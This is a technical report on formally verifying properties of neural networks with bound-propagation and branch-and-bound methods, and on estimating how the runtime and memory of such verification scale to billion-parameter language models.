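# Extrapolating Neural Network Verification to Billion-Parameter Models

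## What a verifier proves and how it computes bounds

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a given set. Engineers ordinarily test a network by running it on sample inputs and inspecting the outputs, which leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchecked. Researchers have used verifiers on networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, classify images, predict flows in power grids and steer taxiing aeroplanes.

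Such proofs take far more computation than running the network, and the amount grows with the network's size. The largest network in the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, had 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Large language models have billions, and some have more than a trillion. Extrapolating from measurements on small networks to models of that size requires knowing what a verifier computes, because the arithmetic of each method determines how its computation grows.

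### The problem and its three verdicts

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in its general form. A network computes a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. For a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of outputs, the verifier must decide whether

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

that is, whether ψ holds of the output for every x in X. In practice verifiers look for an exception, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. If the search covers the whole of X and shows that no exception exists, the property holds.

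*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) supplied a test case that the contest still uses, a set of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. One property concerns an intruder that is near and approaching from the left. For this property, X is the box of inputs that describes the situation, and ψ requires "strong right" to have the best score.

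The most studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of x₀, called the perturbation radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate may change independently by up to ε, so each pixel value in an image may shift slightly. A proof of local robustness covers only the small region around one input. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which covers all inputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The proof required encoding two copies of the network, which doubled the number of neurons, and the search was not limited to a small region.

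To verify robustness, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, as the network's output. If the margin stays above zero throughout X, no permitted change can make the rival win. From here on, f stands for such a single-number output, and proving the property means showing that its minimum over X, written f*, is positive.

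A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the property holds throughout X. "Counterexample found" comes with an input that violates the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. "Unknown" covers every other outcome, including timeouts. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds.

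Incomplete verifiers compute a lower limit on f*. If the limit is positive, f* is positive too and the property holds. If it is negative, f* could lie on either side of zero, so the verdict is "unknown". A sound method therefore proves more properties when its bounds are tighter, meaning closer to the true minimum and maximum. Because a wrong answer is more serious than no answer, VNN-COMP gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen et al.).

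### Interval bounds

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation: they compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's internal values, layer by layer, until they reach the output. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest kind. It keeps one interval per neuron. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer lie between the vectors l and u, and the layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b. Let W⁺ hold the positive entries of W, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ the negative ones. The outputs then lie between

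l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The lower limit of a weighted sum pairs positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest, and the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU, the activation function max(0, y), leaves each end of an interval unchanged if it is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Computing these bounds takes a few matrix-vector products per layer, which is close to the computation needed to run the network.

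IBP's weakness is that it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [-1, 1]. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. IBP correctly finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie in [-2, 2], then adds these intervals to get [-4, 4] for z. But z cannot reach 4, because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Since z = 2x₁, its true range is [-2, 2].

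The property z > −3 is true, but IBP's lower bound is −4, so it can only return "unknown". IBP's interval is sound but twice as wide as the true range, even with only two layers and no ReLU. This looseness compounds in deep networks.

### Linear bounds and unstable neurons

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids the error by working backward from the output. In the example, z has coefficients (1, 1) on y₁ and y₂. Multiplying this row by the first layer's weights gives coefficients (2, 0) on x₁ and x₂. The x₂ terms cancel before CROWN substitutes any intervals, so it gets the exact range, [-2, 2].

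ReLUs complicate this substitution, because a ReLU is not linear over its whole range. Suppose that earlier bounds place a neuron's input y between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU passes y through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and CROWN handles them exactly. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable: it can be on or off within the input set. CROWN then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines,

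αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 3(y + 1)/4, which equals the ReLU at both ends and exceeds it by 0.75 at y = 0. For the lower line, Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU.

To compute a lower bound on the output, CROWN replaces each unstable neuron by its lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies the coefficients by the previous layer's weights and repeats. The coefficients it carries backward form the coefficient matrix, which the papers call the A-matrix. At the input, one linear function of x remains. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is its value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so CROWN doesn't need an optimisation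 solver.

Finding l and u for the hidden neurons takes most of the computation. CROWN obtains them by starting the same backward pass from every neuron in every layer, so the coefficient matrix needs a row for each neuron that it bounds. For a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(m²n³) operations. Running such a network once takes about mn² operations, so computing the bounds takes as much work as on the order of mn runs. This was already practical for networks of modest size on 2018 hardware, when a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one CPU core.

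Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower limit, and the limit remains sound wherever the tuning stops. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum over [-1, 1] is 0. With α = 1, Zhang and colleagues' choice for this interval, the lower line gives f(x) ≥ x/2, whose minimum over the interval is −1/2. With α = 1/2, the two x terms cancel and the lower limit is exactly 0. A verifier can therefore prove f(x) > −1/4 with α = 1/2 but not with α = 1.

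### Branch and bound

Tuning slopes does not always suffice, because a single pair of lines may be too crude at any slope. Complete verifiers then use branch and bound. They pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case. The verifier bounds both cases, sets aside any whose lower limit is positive, and splits the others on another neuron. Given enough time, it either proves every case or splits all the unstable neurons, and in the latter situation each remaining case is a linear problem that can be solved exactly.

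Bound propagation has trouble using the condition that a split adds. In the earlier example, f(x) = max(0, x) − x/2, the ReLU equals x in the case x ≥ 0, so f(x) = x/2. But CROWN's last step minimises over the original interval [-1, 1], which includes inputs outside the case, so it returns −1/2 again. Older verifiers gave the extra condition to a linear programming solver, which is accurate but slow.

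β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds the condition into the bound. For a case in which some neuron's input z is at least zero, it adds the term −βz to the function, with β ≥ 0. Throughout that case the added term is zero or negative, so a lower limit on the sum is also a lower limit on f. In the example z is x itself, the sum is x/2 − βx, and β = 1/2 makes it vanish, which gives the exact limit 0. The case x < 0 works the same way with the sign reversed. As with the slopes, every permitted β gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent looks for a good one. The multipliers also expose combinations of splits that no input satisfies, since the lower limit for an empty case can rise without end. Plain CROWN cannot detect these, which is why Wang and colleagues' combination with branch and bound is complete while CROWN with splitting alone is not.

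β-CROWN was much faster than BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves linear programs. Wang and colleagues tested it on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. On the "Base" network, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and about 208,000 branches per property, with 3% timeouts. BaBSR averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, with 36% timeouts. β-CROWN's speed came from examining far more branches per second, partly because it evaluates them in large batches on a GPU, while BaBSR's linear programs ran on CPUs. The verifier that grew out of this work, α,β-CROWN, won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025.

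### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, in a network's neurons. Every known exact method therefore needs exponential time on some instances. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish a minimum time for verifying ordinary networks and properties.

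Katz and colleagues' measurements show how far a solver's actual work can fall below the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a solver that treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases may end up considering all of them. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, delays the choice. It lets a neuron temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violation, and splits the neuron into two cases only if it keeps needing repair. Its worst case is still exponential, but it proved one property on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network. Splitting a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

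Runtime also depends heavily on the property being verified. For the same ACAS Xu network and input, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at a radius of 0.1. Verifying Wang and colleagues' "Deep" network took only 41 branches per property on average, compared with 208,000 for "Base", but each property in that benchmark had its own radius, so the comparison mixes the effect of the network with that of the property.

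Hard instances exist. The 2025 contest included networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas. The proposer built these networks to test correctness, because the right verdicts are known in advance. Only measurement can show how closely a trained network of ordinary design resembles them.

### From measured costs to larger models

Extending such measurements to a model with billions of parameters takes several steps, and a forecast can go wrong at each one.

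1. Choose a measure of size. Parameter count is the figure that developers publish, but cost follows width, depth, the number of unstable neurons and the effective input dimension (the number of input coordinates that the property allows to vary). Under CROWN's O(m²n³), doubling the width of a fully connected network gives four times the parameters and eight times the work, while doubling the depth gives twice the parameters and four times the work. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ widely in cost.

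2. Fit runtime, memory and bound tightness separately. Any of the three can be the first to fail, and a fast method that fits in memory still proves nothing if its lower limit is far below zero. The choice of time limit affects the fit as well. The contest's organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance in 2025, and a run that needed an hour would appear in their results only as a timeout.

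3. Check soundness at the larger size. The formulas above assume exact arithmetic, and computers round.

4. Count the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest network in the measurements and the target model. A curve that fits well over two powers of ten is weak evidence about what happens four powers further on.

5. Ask what remains provable if the original property turns out to be out of reach. A smaller input region, a single component or a guarantee with a stated chance of error may still be affordable when a proof about the whole model is not.

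## Fitting and extending runtime curves

A complete verifier's runtime has two parts that grow in different ways. First it computes bounds for the hidden neurons, which takes a predictable amount of arithmetic. If those bounds don't settle the property, it splits the problem into cases, and nobody knows in advance how many cases it will need. A rough formula for the total is

T ≈ (N + kS) · c,

where c is the cost of one backward pass of coefficients through the network, N is the number of hidden neurons that need bounds, S is the number of subproblems that branch and bound examines, and k is the number of passes per subproblem. N and c follow from the network's design, while S has to come from measurement.

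The formula assumes that the verifier bounds the hidden neurons once and reuses the result in every subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) explains that existing verifiers work this way because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. In its example network, with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the full computation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored linear bounds on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

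### The cost of bounding every neuron

CROWN needs about one backward pass per neuron to compute tight bounds. An example network is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and each layer has 16,384 hidden neurons per token. The property being verified allows small changes to the numbers that encode the prompt.

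The verifier then has 32 × 1,000 × 16,384 neurons to bound, or about 5 × 10⁸. One pass over the whole prompt takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹³. Each neuron needs one pass for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, but the average neuron is halfway up the network, so its passes cross only half the layers. Together they take as many operations as one full pass, so bounding every neuron takes on the order of 10²² operations.

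The same arithmetic applies to a dense model with a trillion parameters, where "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token.

| | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 100 |
| Tokens in the prompt | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hidden neurons per token and layer | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Backward passes | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per pass | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
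| Total operations | 7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

An accelerator that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost three months for the smaller model. For the larger one, 100,000 such accelerators would need about five months. The larger model has about 140 times as many parameters but needs about 180,000 times as many operations. A factor of 100 comes from its prompt, which is ten times longer, so there are ten times as many neurons to bound and each pass takes ten times as many operations.

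Both totals are probably too low because they leave out attention scores, the products a transformer uses to weigh each token against earlier ones. With 32 attention heads per layer, the smaller model computes about 5 × 10⁸ scores on this prompt, so also bounding them would double the work. With 100 heads per layer, the larger model computes about 5 × 10¹¹, nearly eight times its number of hidden neurons. Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent multiplies the work again because every step repeats the passes, and storing the coefficients is a separate obstacle.

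Interval bounds take little compute and could reduce the work by showing beforehand that some neurons' inputs stay on one side of zero. If they did this for nine neurons in ten, the total work would fall by a factor of ten. This works for ReLUs because they are exactly linear on either side of zero. Many language models instead use smooth activations, which are not exactly linear over any interval, so a verifier would need bounds on all of them.

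Each total also covers only the neighbourhood of one prompt, so it would help if part of one proof could be reused for the next. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are boxes of values at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If a new query's values at that layer fall inside the box, the verifier can stop there. This saves only the work on later layers, so a template halfway up a network can at most double the speed. Matches become rare when different queries leave different neurons unstable, because a template that allows for all of those neurons is too loose to verify. Their method of placing templates was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

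Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen had more success with complete verification in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They grouped images on which a network performs similar computations and verified their neighbourhoods together from an intermediate layer onward. This was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying them one by one. But a twofold or fourfold speedup makes little difference when verifying a single prompt takes 10²² operations.

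### The cost of splitting

In the worst case, every additional split doubles the number of subproblems. A verifier that examines 10⁵ subproblems per second covers 8.6 × 10⁹ in a day, or about 2³³, enough for a full tree of 33 splits. A thousand times as much hardware adds only ten more splits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The small network in Zhou and colleagues' timing example already had 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons.

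The assumed rate is reasonable for small networks. The subproblem counts and runtimes in Zhou and colleagues' results imply that α,β-CROWN processed about 25,000 subproblems per second on the ACAS Xu networks and about 1.2 million per second on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. Their own method processed about 14,000 per second on Quadrotor-2D, a harder control task.

A 7-billion-parameter model would be much slower. Each subproblem takes at least one pass, or 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so processing 10⁵ subproblems per second would need 1,400 of the accelerators assumed above. At that size, the initial bounds take as much computation as 2²⁹ subproblems. Splitting would therefore add little to the total computation for the first 29 levels of a full tree, but each level after that could double the total.

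Verifiers rarely need a full tree, because they close most branches early. The useful quantity is the number of doublings in tree size, log₂ S, and how it grows with the network. Katz and colleagues counted splits amounting to only about 15 doublings per ACAS Xu network. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for five image classifiers, or 7 to 11 doublings.

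Network size alone does not explain these differences. For two handwritten-digit classifiers, L2 and L4, the tree sizes were 163 and 2,535, a ratio of about 16. In another family, Ren and colleagues found tree sizes of 896 for the "Base" network, 877 for "Wide" and 366 for "Deep". Like Wang and colleagues' results, these figures mix the effect of the network with that of the property.

ReluSplitter isolates one cause. This tool rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The following identity shows how such a rewrite can work. Take a neuron whose input y always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, and its output is simply y. But

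y = max(0, y − 2) − max(0, 2 − y) + 2,

and both ReLUs on the right are unstable, since their inputs range from −1 to 1. CROWN's upper line for the first is (y − 1)/2, which equals 1/2 at y = 2. The second contributes nothing there at any slope. The upper bound on the whole expression is therefore 2.5 at y = 2, where the true value is 2. The function has not changed, but the verifier's bound is looser and it has two more neurons to split.

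*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 120 instances on 104 networks that ReluSplitter supplied to the contest. ReluSplitter rewrites networks without changing the functions they compute, so any increase in difficulty comes from the rewrite. A runtime curve fitted to parameter count alone would miss most of that increase.

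Other researchers have tried to shrink the tree. Verifiers normally discard a branch once they have proved it. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduced BICCOS, which reuses the result. If the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on. BICCOS writes this as a linear constraint, or "cutting plane", z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, where z is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. This constraint can tighten the bounds in branches that have not yet split either neuron. BICCOS also checks whether fewer splits would have been enough for the proof, because a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more cases. Earlier methods took their cutting planes from a general integer-programming solver, which may return none before the time limit on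 a large network.

In the *Clip-and-Verify* experiments, BICCOS improved on β-CROWN far more on a small network than on larger ones. On the small network, a digit classifier, it raised the share of images verified from 71.0% to 76.0%, close to the upper limit of 76.5%. On cifar100, a benchmark with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it raised the share only from 59.5% to 60.5%, with an upper limit of 84.0%. Extrapolating the improvement from small networks would greatly overstate it for larger ones.

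Clip-and-Verify uses the linear bounds to shrink the input region. Suppose the verifier must prove that f(x) > 0 on [−1, 1] and has shown that f(x) ≥ x + 0.5. The property then holds wherever x exceeds −0.5, so only [−1, −0.5], a quarter of the original interval, still needs checking. The method does the same in many dimensions and with the constraints that splits create. Its "complete" form also uses these constraints to tighten the bounds of individual hidden neurons.

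On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the runtime fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, complete clipping examined 7% fewer subproblems than the less compute-intensive "relaxed" form but took 2.4 times as long. Fewer subproblems therefore do not guarantee a shorter runtime.

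Speed-ups are easier to compare when expressed as extra levels of a full tree, which is the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up.

| Change | Factor | Extra splits in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-and-Verify on lsnc, counting subproblems | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Clip-and-Verify on lsnc, counting time | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Ren and colleagues' faster tree search, average time | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's joint verification | 2.3 | 1.2 |
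| A thousand times the hardware (assumed) | 1,000 | 10 |

Ren and colleagues' search skips nodes predicted to remain unproved and looks directly for the depth at which a branch becomes provable. The entries are averages or single benchmarks, and a method can do much better on particular problems. Still, if log₂ S rises in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, improvements of this size add only a few neurons to the largest network that can be verified.

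### What average runtimes leave out

Verification papers usually report a tool's average time over the instances it solved, which can hide the growth in runtime that an extrapolation needs to measure. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, β-CROWN averaged 8.25 seconds on CNN-B-Adv, a medium-sized image classifier. On cifar100 and tinyimagenet, two benchmarks with substantially larger networks, it averaged 8.15 and 8.65 seconds. A curve fitted to these averages would be nearly flat, as if network size had almost no effect on runtime.

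The average runtimes cover only verified images, and β-CROWN verified 47.0%, 59.5% and 67.5% of the images in the three cases. Leaving out the hard images creates survivor bias, which can make a better verifier look worse. On the oval22 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 20 properties in 29 seconds on average, while Clip-and-Verify combined with BICCOS verified 27 and averaged 46 seconds because its average included harder properties. The benchmarks for the three cases differ in size and also in their images, radii and training methods.

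Suppose, for example, that five properties take 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds on one network, with a limit of 100 seconds. The tool solves three, with an average of 37 seconds. On a larger network every property takes ten times as long, so the tool solves two, and the average rises by only about half, to 55 seconds. Recording each timeout as 100 seconds does not help, because the average still rises only from 62 to 82 seconds.

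Statisticians call a timeout a censored observation, because it gives a lower limit on the runtime without giving the runtime itself. A fit can use it as such. Suppose the runtime follows

log T = a + b log n + σz,

where n is the size measure and z is standard normal noise. A solved instance contributes to the likelihood the probability density of its measured log-runtime. A timeout at limit L contributes the probability of exceeding L,

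1 − Φ((log L − a − b log n)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Maximising the product over all instances gives a, b and σ. A simpler option is to compare medians, which timeouts leave unchanged as long as the tool solves more than half of the instances.

Fitting a runtime curve requires the raw log, because only a timeout shows that the runtime exceeds the limit, and contest scores do not distinguish a timeout from a crash or an "unknown". SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool in the 2026 contest, returns "unknown" as soon as CROWN and α-CROWN fail to prove the property, which may happen long before the limit. Instances that end in a counterexample belong in a separate fit. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often expose these instances quickly, so including them makes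 proofs look faster than they are.

When the slower run times out, the measured speed-up is only a lower bound. On Quadrotor-2D, α,β-CROWN without clipping hit its limit of three days (259,200 seconds), while complete clipping finished in 78,818 seconds, a speed-up of at least about 3.3 times.

Even a correct treatment of timeouts assumes that the unseen long runtimes follow the same distribution as the short ones, which may not hold here. Under the formula at the start of this section, a property that the initial bounds settle takes about N · c, which grows polynomially. A property that needs a deep tree takes far longer and is likely to time out. The solved instances can therefore follow a polynomial curve even when the runtimes of the timed-out instances grow exponentially. It is safer to fit two separate curves, one for the share of properties that the initial bounds settle at each size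 and one for the number of subproblems for the rest.

### Two curves through the same points

Extrapolators usually fit either a power law, T = a · nᵇ, or an exponential, T = a · rⁿ. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and an exponential is a straight line when only the time axis is logarithmic. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of sizes. If a verifier takes 1 second on a network with one million parameters and 9 seconds on one with three million, the power law T = n² and the exponential T = 3ⁿ⁻¹ both fit exactly, with n in millions.

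| Parameters | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 million | 4 s | 3 s |
| 3 million | 9 s | 9 s |
| 10 million | 100 s | 5.5 hours |
| 1 billion | 12 days | more than 10⁴⁷⁶ s |

Measuring runtime at the middle size would settle the matter only if it could distinguish 4 seconds from 3. Runtimes on a single network vary widely. If their standard deviation is a factor of ten, separating the two values by two standard errors requires about 250 solved instances at that size, even if the other two runtimes are known exactly.

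Few benchmarks test many network sizes under the same conditions. In the 2026 contest, cifar100 and the vision transformer benchmark each had 200 instances on two networks, and tinyimagenet had 200 on one. Das and colleagues used a single size, seven layers of 200 neurons, for every network in their study of proof sharing. That suited their comparison of training methods but does not show how runtime grows with network size. Covering more sizes requires combining benchmarks, whose images, radii and time limits also differ. The contest's rules let each proposer set the time limits, and in 2026 these were about 100 seconds per instance for cifar100 and 1,200 for the much larger VGGNet16.

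One family in the contest, TLLVerifyBench, does span a factor of almost 4,000 in size, from 17,000 to 67 million parameters, but all its networks have only two inputs. A verifier can split a two-dimensional input region into small boxes, but this is infeasible when the property lets thousands of coordinates vary. A curve fitted to this family would show how runtime grows with network size when there are only two inputs, a setting far from that of language models.

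Troxell and colleagues offer a way to vary one factor at a time. Their framework builds networks that are robust by construction and lets the user change depth, width, the number of unstable neurons or the margin. One construction places a small network in front of an arbitrary larger one. For each input coordinate x the front network computes

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β),

where the interval from α to β contains every permitted value of x. Both ReLUs are off throughout, so the front network always outputs t and the larger network receives a single fixed point. Even interval bounds are exact in this case, so any increase in runtime as the larger network grows reflects the cost of the passes alone. Another construction uses pairs of neurons that are each unstable but never off together, which strains the relaxation and the search instead.

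A study could use the first construction to measure how c and N grow, and the second to measure S. Every instance is known to be robust, so a timeout always means that the verifier failed to finish a proof. However, nobody deploys such networks, and S may grow at a different rate on them than on a trained model, so the fit still needs to be checked on ordinary networks.

A simple way to do that check is to fit the curve without the largest network, predict that network's runtime, and compare the prediction with the measured value. If a power law and an exponential both pass, the data do not distinguish between them, and the forecast should give both results. Reporting only the power law assumes that S stays under control, which is what a billion-parameter extrapolation needs to establish.

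## Estimating memory for large models

A forecast for a large model needs a separate memory estimate because a run that exceeds the hardware's memory fails unless the verifier rearranges the computation, whereas a slow run only needs more time. Weights, coefficient matrices and slopes take up most of the memory, and each scales differently.

Memory for the weights is the easiest to predict. In the usual 32-bit format, each parameter takes four bytes, so the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters need 28 GB.

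A CROWN coefficient matrix has one row for each neuron being bounded and one column for each value in the layer that the backward pass has reached. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, it has 4,096² entries, which take 67 MB at four bytes each. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN's memory use is on the order of the largest product nₖnᵥ over any two layers k and v, where nₖ and nᵥ are the numbers of neurons in those layers. Verifiers such as the one in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) store one matrix for lower bounds and another for upper bounds, which doubles the memory.

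Slope tensors hold the α values that α-CROWN tunes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give their shape as

layers × specifications × batch × neurons.

A specification is one quantity to bound, such as the margin over one rival class. The batch size is the number of subproblems that branch and bound processes at once. The verifier stores one copy of the weights for all subproblems but needs a separate set of slopes for each.

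### Dividing the memory between two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large language model training and tested them on two 48 GB GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplication inside a layer, so with two GPUs, each holds half of the weights and half of the coefficient matrix. The test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and the verifier bounded its output for 2,048 inputs at once. Peak memory fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. The weights account for about 4,300 MB of the one-GPU peak. Much of the rest comes from the batch, since storing one number per hidden neuron for all 2,048 inputs takes another 2,100 MB.

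Tensor parallelism loosens the bounds in deeper networks. CROWN needs bounds for the ReLUs between split layers, and computing them exactly would require the GPUs to communicate at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for these neurons instead, and on a small network with three split zones the output bounds moved by hundreds of units. Their memory test halved memory without loosening the bounds because its network had a single hidden layer, where interval bounds are already exact. A forecast for a deep network therefore cannot combine the halved memory with the original bounds.

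Their other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each briefly has the whole matrix, and then each discards the half it received. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on fully connected networks at least 4,096 neurons wide. At widths of 1,024 and below, the overhead of the exchange exceeded the savings.

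Each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices under this scheme, so adding GPUs brings diminishing returns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two.

### Fitting the measurements

The same experiments give a small amount of data on how memory grows. The table adds the size of the weights and the memory predicted by Vorobyov and Ilyushin's own formula, both calculated at four bytes per number.

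| Width | Depth | Weights | Formula | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU, weights sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 268 MB | 336–537 MB | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 8,192 | 4 | 1,074 MB | 1,342–2,147 MB | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| 4,096 | 8 | 537 MB | 604–805 MB | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |

Doubling the width multiplies peak memory on a single GPU by 3.88, which gives an exponent of log₂ 3.88 = 1.96. Doubling the depth multiplies it by 4.40, an exponent of 2.14. Both exponents are near 2, but each comes from only two points, so their errors cannot be estimated from the data.

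Theory supports the width exponent, because weight and coefficient matrices both have h² entries at width h. It does not support the depth exponent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin model the single-GPU peak as

M ≈ (d + C)h²,

where d is the number of layers and C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time, which they take to be between 1 and 4. With C fixed, going from 4 to 8 layers should raise memory by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The measured factor is 4.4.

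The formula also underestimates absolute memory use, giving a seventh to an eleventh of the measured peak at depth 4 and about a twentieth to a twenty-eighth at depth 8. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to items the formula omits, including input tensors, communication buffers, memory lost to fragmentation, and buffers that their library, auto_LiRPA, allocates when it builds its graph of the network. The library's buffers appear to matter most. On the smallest network in the table, the GPU already held 2,272 MB, more than eight times the size of the weights, before the verifier began computing bounds and had any coefficient matrices to store.

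A larger value of C would not fix the formula. Matching the 3,800 MB peak requires C ≈ 53, and the formula then predicts that splitting the weights across two GPUs saves about 2%. The measured saving was 34%, or 1,273 MB. That is nearly five times the size of all the weights, so most of the saving cannot come from dividing them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that the sharded version avoids some of the library's overhead. A verifier with smaller buffers might use far less memory before sharding and save much less from it.

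Beyond the measured range, the memory estimate depends heavily on the depth model. For a network of 32 layers at width 4,096, the power law gives about 320 GB, a straight line through the same two depths gives 94 GB, and the formula gives less than 2.5 GB. The straight line is implausible because it predicts negative memory at a depth of two. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in their protocol but report memory only for 4 and 8. Memory values for depths 2 and 6 would have directly tested the power law.

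Parameter count is a poor predictor of memory use, as it is of runtime. The network with width 4,096 and depth 8 needed more memory than the one with width 8,192 and depth 4, which has about 268 million parameters, twice as many.

### Slopes in branch and bound

Once the verifier starts splitting the problem into subproblems, slopes take up most of the memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons and about 1.5 MB of weights. With 4,096 subproblems per batch, the slope tensors took about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much as the weights. Sharding the weights could save less than 1.5 MB per GPU, while the exchange between GPUs added about 4 MB.

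Peak memory was 211.7 MB for a batch of 512 and 1,537.3 MB for a batch of 4,096. A straight line through these points gives about 22 MB of fixed memory plus 0.37 MB per subproblem. Storing one slope for each of the network's 1,536 neurons would take 6 KB per subproblem, about a sixtieth of the measured amount. Part of the difference probably comes from the specification dimension, since a verifier can keep separate slopes for each quantity it bounds. The optimiser also adds memory. Slope tuning uses Adam by default, according to auto_LiRPA's documentation page *Bound Options*, and Adam stores two running averages for every number it tunes.

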